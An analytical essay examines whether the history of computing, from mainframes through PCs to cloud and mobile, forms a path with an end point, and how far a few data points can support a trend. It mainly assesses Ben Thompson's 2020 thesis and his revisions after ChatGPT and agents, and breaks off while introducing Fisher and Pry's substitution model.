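# Whether the history of computing forms a path with a foreseeable end, and how far a few data points can support a trend

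## The question and the ideas needed to judge it

Most short histories of computing name three kinds of machine. The mainframe was a room-sized computer shared by a whole university or company. The personal computer stood on one person's desk. The smartphone fits in a pocket and relies on remote data centres, known as the cloud, for much of its work. Over this sequence, computers seem to have moved closer to the user and towards constant availability. That movement could well be complete, because a computer in a pocket can hardly get much closer to its user. The technology analyst Ben Thompson drew this conclusion in 2020, in Stratechery's *The End of the Beginning*. Judging it takes some history and some care about inference, since three machines are very few points from which to draw conclusions about a fourth. The same difficulty arises with measured trends, such as the number of transistors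 on a chip.

### How people used each generation of machine

In the 1950s and early 1960s, most programmers never touched the computer that ran their programs. They punched the program onto cards, handed in the deck and came back later for a printout. In *The Compatible Time Sharing System (1961–1973)*, Walden and Van Vleck (2011) describe the routine at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where an auxiliary machine copied the cards to tape and the main computer, an IBM model that cost about $3.5 million, then worked through the tape one job at a time. This method, called batch processing, kept the computer busy but wasted the programmer's time. *An Experimental Time-Sharing System* (Corbató, Daggett and Daley, 1962) reports that each mistake in a program took several hours to remove, if not a whole day.

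Time-sharing let several people use one computer at once, each at a typewriter wired to it. Fernando Corbató's group at MIT first showed such a system working in November 1961. A supervisor program ran each person's program for a short burst and then moved to the next. It was designed to give every user a turn about every fifth of a second, so that the computer would seem to respond to each of them alone. With n people working, each had on average 1/n of the computer's speed, which hardly mattered while they were typing and correcting. Corbató and colleagues observed that users accustomed to a prompt answer found a delay of even a fraction of a minute exasperating.

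Minicomputers got around the problem by making the machine cheap instead. Digital Equipment Corporation introduced the PDP-8 in 1964 at prices starting from $16,000, when most computers cost between $100,000 and $1 million, according to the Computer History Museum's *Minicomputers*. A laboratory could give one to a single researcher or job. The museum's *Smaller is Better* mentions small-business accounts, factory control and scientific data collection among the uses.

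The personal computer followed from the microprocessor, a whole processor on one chip. *Bell's Law For the Birth and Death of Computer Classes*, an article by Gordon Bell, who had designed minicomputers at Digital, gives the dates. The Altair kit appeared in 1975. Machines for homes and classrooms from Apple, Commodore and Radio Shack followed in 1977, and by 1979 the spreadsheet program VisiCalc had given offices a reason to buy. Owners kept their programs and files on the machine and did not have to wait for other users.

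In the mid-1990s, people began using web browsers to reach documents and programs on other computers, so their own operating system mattered less. Smartphones then moved the screen and keyboard off the desk. Phone users today read mail or follow maps that a distant data centre stores and partly computes, and they can open the same mail on a laptop.

The list makes the history look tidier than it was. In *Finding a Story for the History of Computing*, the historian Thomas Haigh (2018) gives the dates that overview histories typically attach to it (mainframes up to 1965, minicomputers to about 1975, personal computers to the mid-1990s, the Internet since). He calls the scheme misleading because old kinds of machine stay in use and stay important. By his account, minicomputers mattered much more in the early 1980s, after the personal computer had arrived, than in the late 1960s. Old and new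 ways of computing overlapped from the start. MIT's Compatible Time-Sharing System was called "compatible" because batch jobs kept running in the background on the same computer while people worked at the typewriters.

### Stages and measurements

A list like this is a stage history, a few named eras in order with no measured quantity. Its author chooses how many eras there are. Thompson's argument relies on three, and the scheme that Haigh criticises has four. The Next Platform's *Gordon Bell*, a tribute to the engineer, has six, one for each decade from the 1960s to the 2010s, and suggests generative AI for the 2020s. In 1962, Corbató and colleagues also opened with three stages, but theirs were the building of hardware, the arrival of compilers (programs that translate a programming language into machine instructions) and time-sharing. Because these lists contain no measured quantities,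 no measurement could settle which is right.

A measured trend is a series of dated values of one defined quantity, such as the number of computations per second that a dollar buys. Two such values are enough to calculate a slope, which is the change in the quantity divided by the time it took. Extrapolation extends a pattern in past data, such as this slope, to dates or values outside those data. A stage history gives dates but no quantity. It can show that the personal computer came after the mainframe and the phone came after the personal computer, but not whether the second step was as large as the first. The size of the steps matters because steps that stay the same size suggest more to come, while shrinking steps may be approaching a limit.

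So someone has to supply a scale, and several people have. Haigh (2021), in slides for a talk on how computers became universal, lists long-run changes that continue across the eras: more computing power, smaller size, lower cost and better power efficiency. Bell sorted computers into classes by price, each with its own programming environment, network and user interface, and argued that a new class forms about once a decade. A Microsoft Research presentation reproduces a chart by David Culler of Berkeley that plots the logarithm of the number of people per computer against the year. Its labels go from mainframe through minicomputer, workstation, PC and laptop to handheld organiser, followed by three question marks.

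A scale helps only if it measures the same quantity at every point. MIT had its $3.5 million IBM machine by 1963, and the PDP-8 cost $16,000 a year later. Plotted as two points on a line called "the price of a computer", they show a fall by a factor of more than 200 in about a year. Another year at that rate would have brought the price to roughly $75, which did not happen. The two machines did very different amounts of work, so the line did not track the price of a fixed amount of computing.

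Whether computing appears to be nearing an end also depends on the scale. The distance between a person and the nearest computer has fallen from a few hundred metres to an arm's length to nearly nothing. It cannot fall below zero, so the phone looks like the last stage, or close to it. Culler's scale, the logarithm (to base ten) of the number of people per computer, has no lower limit. It is 3 when a thousand people share a mainframe, 0 when each person has one computer, and −1 when each has ten, counting those in the phone, the watch, the car and the thermostat. It could fall to −2 and beyond. Both scales are reasonable descriptions of the same machines, so judging a claim that computing has reached its end point requires knowing which quantity is meant, and the names of the eras don't specify one.

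### The vocabulary of growth

Exponential growth is growth by a constant factor per unit of time. A quantity that doubles every year goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, so the amount added rises each year. A quantity that grows exponentially by a factor G over a period T doubles every T × ln 2 / ln G, where ln is the natural logarithm. This interval is called the doubling time.

On an ordinary chart, a series that grows exponentially stays near the bottom and then rises steeply, which makes it hard to read. A logarithmic scale shows equal ratios as equal distances, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

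The best-known measured trend in computing is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip grows exponentially, usually stated as doubling about every two years. It goes back to a 1965 forecast by the engineer Gordon Moore. The exact doubling time makes a large difference over decades. Bell's article gives a hundredfold increase in component density per decade, which by the formula above means a doubling every 18 months, while doubling every two years gives a factor of only 32. Over thirty years, the first rate multiplies density by a million and the second by about 33,000.

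Hardly anything grows exponentially forever. Growth that runs into a limit is usually described by an S-curve, or sigmoid, which rises almost exponentially at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. For example, one household in a town of 1,000 households might buy a new device, and the number of owners might at first double every year. If the doubling continued, 1,024 households would own the device after ten years, which is more than the town has. Under the logistic curve, the most common S-curve, the number of owners after t years is 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 2^−t), which levels off at 1,000.

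| Year | Doubling every year | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 | Owners added on the S-curve in the last two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 12 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 44 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 144 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 302 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 298 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 943 | 139 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 985 | 42 |

The inflection point of an S-curve is where it stops getting steeper and begins to flatten. Here it comes just before year 10, when half the households own the device and yearly additions peak. Business writers often use the term for the moment when growth takes off, which is nearly the opposite. The percentage rate of growth starts to fall long before the inflection point. Between years 6 and 8, the number of owners multiplies by 3.4, while the exponential multiplies by 4. On a logarithmic scale, the logistic curve bends downwards along its whole length,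 very slightly at first, and the inflection point is not visible.

### Three separate questions

Thompson's conclusion combines three claims, about whether the stages form one path, whether that path will continue, and whether it has an end. Each can be true or false independently of the others.

The claim about a single path is historical. To defend it, someone has to name a property that changes in the same direction from each stage to the next. Closeness to the user fits fairly well. The location of the computing fits badly, because it moved from a shared central machine to the desk and then, with the cloud, largely back to shared central machines. Corbató and colleagues wanted a computer that many people could use at once from consoles that might be far away, somewhat as they used a telephone exchange. A phone with a cloud service behind it has more in common with that than with a personal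 computer of 1980. Size hasn't changed in a single direction either. Bell points out that a person could walk inside a computer in the early 1950s, and that by 2010 the largest would fill a building while the smallest were heading for the inside of the human body. The range of sizes widened at both ends over those sixty years, and pocket-sized computers fall somewhere within it.

Even a perfectly regular trend can stop at any time, so the second claim needs separate support, most naturally from whatever has driven the changes in computers. People who accept much the same history disagree about what comes next. Thompson thinks another shift on the scale of the earlier ones may not be coming. Bell expected at least one more class, dust-sized wireless sensors in everything and everyone. The Next Platform goes further and argues that Bell's law cannot run out, because it concerns whole systems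 and not transistors. That is hard to reconcile with Bell's own explanation. *Bell’s Law for the birth and death of computer classes* (2007), the technical report that preceded his article, gives the exponential rise in transistor density as the main reason classes have come and gone since 1971. If he was right about the cause, a long slowdown in chip improvement should eventually slow the arrival of new kinds of computer.

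A path has an end in the strict sense if it has a definite last point, even one that nobody has reached yet. A path can also stop before its end because money runs out or physical limits prevent further progress. In the household example, the size of the town fixes the end at 1,000 owners, and someone who knew the town could have named that number in year 0. Thompson's endpoint is similar, since it rests on the idea that access cannot be more continuous than continuous. Haigh means something else when he writes that the story of "the computer" now seems to have a recognisable end. In his account, the category is dissolving. Televisions, cars and thermostats contain more computers than ever, and people who text or watch films on a phone do not think of themselves as computing. The story could end in this sense however much the machines continued to change.

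## The argument that cloud and mobile completed the path

In January 2020 Thompson argued in Stratechery, his newsletter on the technology business, that the earlier upheavals in computing were steps in one movement, and that this movement could go no further. His argument gave a reason to doubt that another upheaval was coming, though many people in the software business expected one. The web had weakened the companies that dominated the personal computer, and the smartphone had weakened them further, so it seemed that something would eventually do the same to Apple, Google and Amazon. Candidates included augmented reality, which lays images over the user's view of the world, and voice assistants.

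### The argument in four premises

Thompson divides a computer system into layers. The input and output (I/O) layer is the part a person touches and sees, such as a card reader, keyboard or screen, and behind it sit the applications and the data. On a mainframe running batch jobs, these layers formed one unit, so people had to bring their cards to the machine and wait. The office personal computer put a keyboard and screen on the worker's desk, while more and more of the programs and data sat on a server elsewhere on the company's network. This partly separated the layers, but the worker still had to be at the desk and on the network. Cloud data centres then let people reach applications and data from anywhere, and phones let them carry the I/O layer with them. Thompson counts the cloud and the phone as one stage because only the combination makes computing continuous.

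His argument has four premises:

1. The mainframe, the personal computer with its office server, and the cloud with the phone are stages of one movement, in which the I/O layer separated from applications and data.
2. The movement has two fixed ends. It starts with batch computing in one place and finishes with continuous computing everywhere.
3. Computing in 2020 stood at the far end.
4. Movement along this scale drove the earlier changes of dominant company, from IBM to Microsoft and then to Apple, Google and Amazon.

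If all four hold, there may be no large shift coming and nothing to displace the leading companies. Smaller innovations would benefit those companies. The owners of the largest cloud data centres (hyperscalers) were best placed to handle the data from connected devices, and Thompson saw glasses, watches and voice control as extensions of the phone.

He restated the idea in January 2021, again for Stratechery, as a shift along two axes, place and time. Computing had moved from a central location to anywhere, and from batches to continuous use. That version is easier to test, because a machine can change on one axis without changing on the other.

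### Fitting the machines to the line

Thompson's line goes straight from the mainframe to the personal computer and leaves out minicomputers. Yet early in the essay he credits Digital Equipment Corporation, Data General, Wang and others with challenging IBM's mainframe monopoly, and says personal computers disrupted them scarcely a decade later. Minicomputers would fit the place axis well enough, somewhere between the computer centre and the desk. But they fit the premise about dominance badly, because no minicomputer maker appears in the list of dominant companies. Including them would add a move along the axis that did not produce a new dominant company.

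Thompson has a reason for joining cloud and mobile, but he has not always joined them, and he has divided the same history in several other ways. Memex's *What's the next big technological epoch?* describes his 2014 scheme of three epochs, each with a core technology and a "killer app". He later summarised them as the PC, the web and mobile. Stratechery's *The Great Bifurcation*, from December 2021, divides the history into eras of hardware under IBM, software under Microsoft, and online services. Stratechery's *AI and the Big Five*, from January 2023, gives cloud and mobile separate epochs.

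| Date | Stages so far | Stage to come |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | Mainframe; PC with office server; cloud with mobile | Possibly none of the same size |
| December 2021 | Hardware; software; services | The metaverse (life and work wholly online) |
| January 2023 | PC; Internet; cloud; mobile | AI |
| August 2025 | The three stages of 2020 | Possibly agents and augmentation |

History can reasonably be divided differently for different questions. In 2023 Thompson wanted to know which companies had gained from each change, so he needed separate entries for the cloud and the phone. But the 2020 conclusion depends on one particular division, into three stages with two transitions. The rule that such transitions bring new companies to the top is therefore based on only two cases.

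A worse problem for the claim about layers is that the separation went backwards. The typewriters of MIT's time-sharing system already kept the I/O layer apart from the applications and data. In Stratechery's *Thin Is In*, published in February 2026, Thompson describes the terminals of the 1970s the same way, calling them thin clients, devices that handle only typing and display while another machine does the computing. The personal computer was a thick client that put the screen, keyboard and computing on one desk, so it rejoined the layers that the terminal had separated. Thompson now classes the phone as a thick client too, because its whole interface runs on the phone and the server supplies only data. He classes AI chatbots as thin clients, like the terminals, because the user types a line of text and a data centre does all the important work.

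The sequence thin, thick, thick, thin does not move in one direction. The axes of place and time support Thompson's argument better than the layers do, because a personal computer was closer to its user than most terminals and needed no turn-taking, regardless of its effect on the architecture. The strongest version of the argument therefore drops the layers and keeps the two axes.

### What follows from reaching the end of a scale

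Thompson's argument has a stronger basis than a forecast that computers will keep getting smaller because they always have. Access that is already continuous and available anywhere has reached a limit by definition, so he did not need to know how fast the change had gone or assume that its causes would stay the same. He also hedged, writing that a new shift "may not" be on the horizon, and the one-line summary in Stratechery's index of articles is that the era of paradigm changes "may be over".

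The limit is narrow, though, because place and time measure only a person's access to a computer, not what the computer can do. A phone that can only store a letter and a phone that can write one score the same on both axes. Similarly, a library that never closes cannot extend its hours, but it may still buy different books or start answering its readers' questions for them.

Computing had also probably not quite reached the end of the path in 2020. In a 2016 passage that he quotes in Stratechery's 2023 essay, Thompson wrote that voice would extend computing from situations where people could spare their eyes and hands to "effectively everywhere". By that standard, a phone that needs eyes and hands does not make computing available everywhere. In 2021 he also put the number of people with Internet access at over four billion, a little more than half the world. Neither point defeats the argument,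 because Thompson was describing the most advanced way of using computers rather than how widely it had spread, and if little of the path remains, there is room for only small improvements.

The premise about dominant companies has a bigger gap. The conclusion requires that movement along this scale was the only thing that could bring down a leader, and Thompson's history shows at most that it was one of the things that could. Even that is uncertain, because IBM itself sold the machine that made the personal computer standard in offices. By Thompson's own later account, IBM bought the chip from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft to get a product out quickly. Compaq then reverse-engineered the BIOS, the basic software built into the machine, which made it possible for other makers to build compatible computers. Market power passed to Intel and Microsoft. A different purchasing decision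 might have kept IBM dominant through the same move from the computer centre to the desk.

The evidence from the step to cloud and mobile is also mixed. In the 2023 Stratechery essay, Thompson observes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all winners of earlier eras, built most of the core cloud infrastructure, and that two existing companies, Apple and Google, came to dominate mobile. Microsoft failed in phones but kept a leading place through the cloud. So one of the two transitions brought a change of leader that might have gone differently, and the other mostly changed the ranking of companies that were already large.

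### The comparison with car makers

Thompson opens the 2020 essay with a count of American car companies by founding date, taken from two Wikipedia articles and leaving out steam cars, motorcycles, buggies and tractors. The first company dates from 1895, and 34 more followed in the next five years. Another 233 followed in the first decade of the twentieth century, and 168 between 1910 and 1919. The pace kept falling until the 1980s, which had none. Thompson says General Motors, Ford and Chrysler already dominated by 1920, although Chrysler was founded in 1925, and mostly had the market to themselves until imports started arriving in the 1970s. Yet the car changed American life chiefly after these companies became dominant, through suburbs and big-box shops. Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Google might be this century's equivalents, and the effects of computing on society might be only starting.

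The car example shows that an industry can settle down to a few companies while its product goes on transforming everything around it, so a lack of new computer companies does not imply a lack of change. But the example is weak evidence that computing had settled by 2020. Thompson gives a count of car companies but no matching count of computing companies, so computing in 2020 could correspond to the car industry in 1920 or in 1905.

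Thompson also chose cars as the comparison. Benedict Evans, the analyst whose view he was answering, had pointed to railways and ocean liners, whose owners were secure for about a century and then failed to move into airlines. Starting from railways instead of cars would lead a reader to expect something to bypass today's leaders. The 2020 essay doesn't show why computing should resemble one more than the other. One reason to doubt the comparison with cars is that the group of car makers was stable while the purpose of a car was stable too. A car built in 1960 did much the same job as one built in 1920, while computers have kept acquiring jobs that their earlier owners never bought them for.

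Even within the car industry, the count leaves out important challengers. It covers only new American companies, although the serious competition came from established foreign ones, and it stops at the end of the century, before Tesla was founded in 2003. A forecaster in 1920 who said that the leading companies would stay ahead would have been right for about fifty years. That is a very good record for a business forecast, but it does not show that the industry had reached an endpoint.

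### Early readers, and Thompson's second thoughts

The essay persuaded some people who did not want to believe it. Allen Pike, who runs the software company Steamclock, had built his career on the shifts from Windows programs to web apps and then to mobile. In *Ode to the Beginning*, Pike (2020) called the theory "unsettlingly plausible". His evidence was that more and more of the product ideas he came across would be a hundred times easier for Apple, Google or Amazon to add to their existing products than for a new business to attempt. He saw some benefits in a settled industry, where code might still matter in 25 or 50 years and companies would have reason to invest in teaching and documentation. But he hoped for one more revolution that would change how people write software. He considered chatbots as a candidate and rejected them, less than three years before the AI company OpenAI released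 its chatbot ChatGPT.

Thompson discussed the essay with James Allworth, his co-host on the weekly *Exponent Podcast*, on 17 January 2020 (Thompson, 2020). In the episode notes, they ask whether mobile and very large clouds are the natural endpoint "for this stage of technology". That qualification allows for another stage afterwards.

By January 2021 Thompson was less sure that anything had ended, and concluded in Stratechery that in information technology "very little is settled". He argued that the economics of the Internet did lead to a few giant companies, but that politics might undo the result. Facebook and Twitter had just removed the American president from their services after the attack on the Capitol, and politicians in Germany, France and India had objected to private American companies holding such power. Thompson expected some governments and companies to look for open systems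 that no single firm could switch off.

Later that year, in the Stratechery article *The Death and Birth of Technological Revolutions*, he explained what he had meant in 2020. He wrote that the period after the dot-com crash had reached its natural endpoint in market structure, and that whatever came next would look very different. This is a smaller claim than the original, since it means only that the existing contest was over and leaves open whether a new one might begin. It is also much harder to refute, because almost any new technology could count as "whatever came next".

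Thompson made this remark while disagreeing with Carlota Perez, an economist who divides the period since 1771 into five technological revolutions. Each revolution has an installation period, when speculators pay for new infrastructure and usually lose their money in a crash, followed by a deployment period, when the technology spreads through the whole economy. Each period lasts about three decades. The current revolution began with Intel's microprocessor in 1971, so it includes the personal computer, the web and the smartphone. In 2019, Perez thought this revolution was still at its turning point, much like the 1930s, and that AI was among the technologies that society had yet to give a direction. Thompson suspected instead that the revolution was maturing, and considered whether cryptocurrency was the start of the next one. He soon moved towards her view. The summary of a follow-up on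 Stratechery describes the revolution as "probably still in deployment, not mature".

The disagreement is partly about how large a change to count as one unit. If Perez is right, generative AI could be as large a change as its supporters believe and still be a late product of the revolution that began in 1971. Thompson used a smaller unit, counting the arrival of the smartphone as a whole paradigm shift, and it is fair to judge his prediction by that unit. Thompson and Allworth returned to the subject on the podcast in 2021, in *Are we in the middle of the IT revolution*. They asked, without using the word "endpoint", whether the industry was halfway through a revolution or on the verge of something new.

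### Revisions after ChatGPT

ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In January 2023, three years after suggesting that there might be no large shift coming, Thompson called AI a new epoch in technology. He did not at first revise his view of the path, and he expected AI to fit well with what Apple and Amazon already did.

Thompson revised the argument in August 2025, in Stratechery's *Paradigm Shifts and the Winner's Curse*, which dates the smartphone era from the iPhone in 2007 to ChatGPT in 2022. He reprints his drawing of the three stages and adds to it, suggesting that a paradigm of agents and augmentation may follow the cloud and the phone. Agents are AI systems that do work without human involvement. Augmentation means devices, such as glasses, that would show people what they need when they need it, with generative AI creating the display on the spot. In 2020, he had treated glasses as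 an extension of the phone.

In the new drawing, Thompson labels the place of the agent stage "Anywhere". He admits that "autonomous" would probably be a better word, but he wanted to keep to the theme of "where". Computing had already reached "anywhere" in the original drawing. An agent is new because it keeps working when the person has stopped paying attention, which is a change in who does the work. The original axes had no way to show that change, so he stretched the meaning of "anywhere" to cover it.

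Thompson also drew a lesson about companies that conflicts with the 2020 essay. Nokia and Microsoft failed in smartphones partly because they mistook their earlier dominance for an advantage. He imagines an analyst in 2007 who predicts that Nokia will be fine once it makes a modern operating system, that Microsoft will copy the iPhone and use its lead in applications, and that Google is the company in danger. He recognizes some of this analyst's reasoning in his own 2023 article. He now thinks it is better to assume that success in the last paradigm handicaps a company in the next. Apple was betting that people would want an iPhone first and accept good-enough AI on it, while Amazon was betting that AI would become another commodity it could rent out, and both bets suited the companies' existing businesses suspiciously well.

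Stratechery's *Agents Over Bubbles* (2026) goes further. Writing in March 2026, Thompson identifies three turning points in large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

- ChatGPT, in November 2022, showed the public what the models could do. It often made mistakes, and users had to check its answers.
- OpenAI's o1, in September 2024, worked through a problem and reconsidered its answer before giving it. This made the answers more reliable and needed far more computing for each one.
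- Opus 4.5, a model that OpenAI's rival Anthropic released in November 2025, became much more useful in December through Claude Code, a program that directs the model. Given a programming task, an agent of this kind has the model write code, runs the code to see if it works and tries again if it does not, with no need for the user. Thompson credits OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, from the same December, with similar ability.

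He calls each of these a paradigm as well as an inflection point, in the business sense of a take-off. The gaps between them are 22 months and 14 months, whereas his smartphone paradigm lasted fifteen years, which makes them different units. On the scale Thompson used in 2020, all three belong to one change, so they don't count as three refutations of his essay that year or show that paradigm shifts have sped up tenfold.

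### One prediction failed and the other has partly held

The prediction that no large shift lay ahead can be defended. People mostly reach AI through a phone or a browser, and data centres do the computing, exactly as in the last of the 2020 stages. On this view, AI is one more service within continuous computing, as Apple and Amazon were betting. Thompson's endpoint still holds as a statement about access, because computing was already available anywhere and nobody has found a way to extend it further.

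The argument failed as a prediction about paradigms, and his own later writing treats it that way. The standard way of using a computer has been to learn an interface and operate it step by step. With a chatbot, the user describes the result in ordinary language, and with an agent, the user may never see the steps in between. Programmers who give agents tasks lasting hours face new routine problems, such as directing several agents at once and making sure something checks their output. The change was still limited in March 2026, when far more people used chatbots than agents, and agents did best where a machine could verify the result, as in coding. But it went well beyond the accessories the 2020 essay allowed for.

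The incumbents have done better than the argument that their position was secure. In Stratechery's *Checking In on AI and the Big Five* (2025), Thompson judged that AI strengthened the existing businesses of Apple and Meta and the cloud businesses of Amazon and Microsoft, but threatened Google's search business and possibly Microsoft's office software. He ranked Google first in both infrastructure and data, and Google had also invented the transformer, the design on which the models rely. Yet he concluded that OpenAI had won the consumer market. A company outside the big five could not have done that if incumbents' advantages had been as insurmountable as they seemed to him in 2020.

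Revenue shows how large the newcomers have become. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, August 2026) gives one source's figure for annualised revenue at the end of July. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, late September) also relies on unnamed sources. If both figures are roughly right, two companies that Thompson's 2020 essay does not mention were together taking in about $135 billion a year. Tom's Hardware put the planned 2026 capital spending of four older companies, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, at about $725 billion, more than five times as much. The ratio shows who can afford to build the data centres, but it doesn't measure who is winning, because it compares investment with revenue.

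The two groups depend on each other. In March 2026 Microsoft announced an office package at $99 per user per month, twice the price of its previous top tier, and launched it with Copilot Cowork, an agent product that relies on Anthropic. Microsoft had meant to treat models as interchangeable. Thompson argues in Stratechery that this no longer works, because an agent's quality depends on how well the model and the software directing it fit together, and profits tend to go to whoever integrates them. Apple licensed Google's Gemini model. Amazon looks stronger than it did in 2025. A May 2026 Stratechery summary describes it as behind when the industry was mainly training models, but well placed now that running them matters more.

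The model companies still need the hyperscalers. In an essay in *2026.46*, a weekly edition from November (Thompson and Sharp, 2026), Thompson discusses Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public. Anthropic earned high margins on running its models for customers, but it used most of its computing for research and development. Competition with other laboratories determines how much it spends on that research, and without some outside constraint the spending looked likely to overtake revenue. High revenue does not yet give a company in this position the security that IBM or Microsoft once had.

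The large cloud companies have kept their position for four years, through a shift that, on this argument, should not have happened, but they have not kept newcomers out. Four years is a short time. Intel's microprocessor appeared in 1971, and it was another ten years before IBM released the personal computer that gave Microsoft and Intel control of the industry. If the incumbents do last, place and time will have had little to do with it. The November essay followed elections in which voters across the United States backed measures against new data centres. Thompson thinks lasting opposition would favour the large cloud companies, because they already own sites they can rebuild and have more political influence than smaller rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic would find it harder to build their own data centres and would go on renting.

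## How to tell whether one technology succeeded another

Thompson treats the personal computer as the successor to the mainframe, and the phone with its cloud as the successor to the personal computer. A later technology succeeds an earlier one if it takes over its function, and is an addition if people start using it but keep the earlier one. If each kind of computer replaces the last, computing has a single leading edge, and it makes sense to ask whether that edge can move further. If new kinds join the old ones, several lines of development can continue at once, and one can end without affecting the rest.

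### Four readings of the same eras

Benedict Evans, whose view Thompson was answering, sees separate breaks where Thompson sees one movement. In *How to lose a monopoly*, Evans (2020) starts from the "moat", a structural barrier that keeps competitors out even when they have a better product. IBM's moat around the mainframe and Microsoft's around the PC operating system both held, but the companies lost control of the industry because customers and programmers moved to something outside the moat. Evans therefore distinguishes dominance in a product's own market, which IBM still had in mainframes in 2020, from power over the whole industry, which it had lost long before.

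Evans doubts that the antitrust case against Microsoft, a rival explanation for its decline, was decisive. The US Department of Justice and 20 states brought the case in May 1998 (Stapp, 2020, *Ghosts of Antitrust Past*). It ended in 2001 with no remedy that concerned phones, and Microsoft had been selling mobile software since 1996. Nokia, Palm and RIM (the maker of the BlackBerry) also failed in smartphones, though they had no antitrust trouble.

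Evans thought it unwise to claim that there would never be another such break. He later put the interval between platform shifts at 10 to 15 years, listing mainframes, PCs, the web, smartphones and generative AI (Evans, *AI eats the world*, May 2026). His account of moats gives no reason for the breaks to come at any particular interval, since another way of meeting the same needs could appear at any time. It also gives no reason for them to stop. Thompson can be right only if the breaks had a common cause that no longer operates.

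The same history can also look like a swing between shared central machines and local ones, from time-sharing to the PC and then to the cloud. In 1968 T. H. Myer and Ivan Sutherland described a similar cycle in computer graphics. While trying to design a processor for drawing pictures on a screen, they kept adding commands until it was nearly a full computer. They then felt compelled to give it a subsidiary processor, which began to grow in the same way. They called this the wheel of reincarnation.

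The Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, describes the general pattern in its entry *wheel of reincarnation*. Designers move a function from the main processor to special hardware to make it faster. The special hardware gains computing power until someone notices that having two different processors is wasteful and moves the function back. The entry lists several of these cycles in graphics, and at least one or two in processors for communications and floating-point arithmetic.

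This wheel concerns the parts of one computer system, so applying it to time-sharing, the PC and the cloud is an analogy. A cycle also continues only while each arrangement gives people some reason to leave it. In *Origins of the frame buffer device* (2023), a discussion on The Unix Heritage Society's mailing list, the programmer Rob Pike remarked that the wheel seemed to have been stuck for about a decade. Another member answered that the history of graphics processors showed it turning decade after decade. The wheel is a poor basis for predicting that computing will soon move back to the desk, because experts disagree about whether it is turning even in the field where it was first described.

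Under Gordon Bell's law of computer classes, the number of classes grows because many older ones survive in their own price ranges after a new one forms. For 2010, Bell expected annual sales to run from tens of machines at around $100 million each to billions of phone-sized devices at under $100. But he also wrote that classes can die. Any computer can do the work of another if it has enough memory and the right connections, so a cheap class can replace an expensive one once its performance has risen far enough. High production volume helps the cheap class catch up by lowering its costs. *Bell’s Law For the Birth and Death of Computer Classes* puts the fall in unit cost at 10 to 15% each time the total number of units ever made doubles, so making ten times as many units lowers the cost of each by 30 to 42%.

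Thompson once held a similar view. In Stratechery's *The State of Consumer Technology at the End of 2014*, he called the PC, the Internet and mobile "largely complementary", because people had added new forms of computing to the ones they already used. New companies had eclipsed the old ones without taking away their business. He noted that mainframes technically still existed but minicomputers did not. He also expected another epoch, with wearable devices, Bitcoin and messaging services as candidates for its core technology. By January 2020, he instead saw the history of computing as a single line of development with an end.

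| Reading | What happens to older machines | What to expect after cloud and mobile |
|---|---|---|
| One line (Thompson in 2020) | They lose their place at the leading edge | Small improvements |
| Separate breaks (Evans) | They survive but lose influence | Another break, of unknown kind |
| A swing (by analogy with Myer and Sutherland) | Their way of working goes out of use and later returns | More local computing |
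| A growing family (Bell; Thompson in 2014) | Many survive, and cheaper classes absorb some | Another class beside the existing ones |

The forecasts in the last column are hard to check in advance, but we can distinguish between the readings fairly well by looking at what happened to older machines, which is on record.

### What Kuhn and Dosi meant by a paradigm

Thompson and Evans both describe the eras as paradigms. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn gave the word its modern sense in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). A paradigm in his main sense is an achievement that a community of scientists accepts as a model, such as Newton's mechanics. It defines their standard problems and what counts as a good solution. Scientists spend most of their research solving puzzles within the paradigm, which Kuhn called normal science. When failures persist and accumulate, they may adopt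 a rival paradigm, which changes the problems they work on and how they judge solutions.

The economist Giovanni Dosi adapted the idea in a 1982 article, *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*. He defined a technological paradigm as a pattern for solving selected technical problems with selected scientific principles and materials. A technological trajectory is the normal course of improvement within that pattern, as engineers trade off qualities such as speed, cost and power consumption.

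The move from vacuum tubes to semiconductors was a change of paradigm under this definition. Engineers adopted new materials that worked on different physical principles, and much of what they knew about tubes no longer applied. A change of trajectory is smaller, because the direction of improvement changes but the materials and physics stay the same. For example, around 2005 chip makers largely stopped raising processor clock speeds and began to put several processors on each chip.

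The number of paradigms in computing depends on whose problems we consider. For people who design circuits, the PC and the smartphone belong to one paradigm, since both run on microprocessors made with CMOS, the process used to make nearly all modern chips. Bell puts the break at 1971, when the microprocessor appeared, and traces every later class of computer to it.

For phone makers, the iPhone did change the paradigm. Evans explains that Nokia, Palm, RIM and Microsoft had built their platforms and habits around the hardware and networks of 2000, whereas Apple designed for those of 2010. To compete, the older companies had to throw away their platforms and start again. With hindsight, Evans thinks Microsoft needed an entirely new, free, open-source operating system that ran no Windows programs, a suggestion Bill Gates would have found absurd in 2007.

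In Kuhn's account, scientists mostly abandon the old paradigm when they adopt a new one, because two incompatible theories cannot both be right about the same thing. But people can use old and new machines together, as when a bank keeps its accounts on a mainframe and gives its staff laptops. So even a clear change of paradigm does not show whether the new technology succeeded the old one. To determine that, we need data on what people bought and used.

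### Fisher and Pry's test of market share

A simple way to measure a replacement comes from Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*. It applies to two technologies that satisfy the same need. If the newer one has a share f of their combined market, the older one has 1 − f. The model assumes that the ratio f/(1 − f) grows by a constant factor each year, so that its logarithm plotted against time forms a straight line:

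ln(f/(1 − f)) = c(t − t₀)

Here t is the date, t₀ is the date when each technology has half the market, and c sets the speed. The share f follows the logistic S-curve, growing at the rate c × f × (1 − f). Fisher and Pry called the time from a 10% share to a 90% share the takeover time, which is about 4.4/c.

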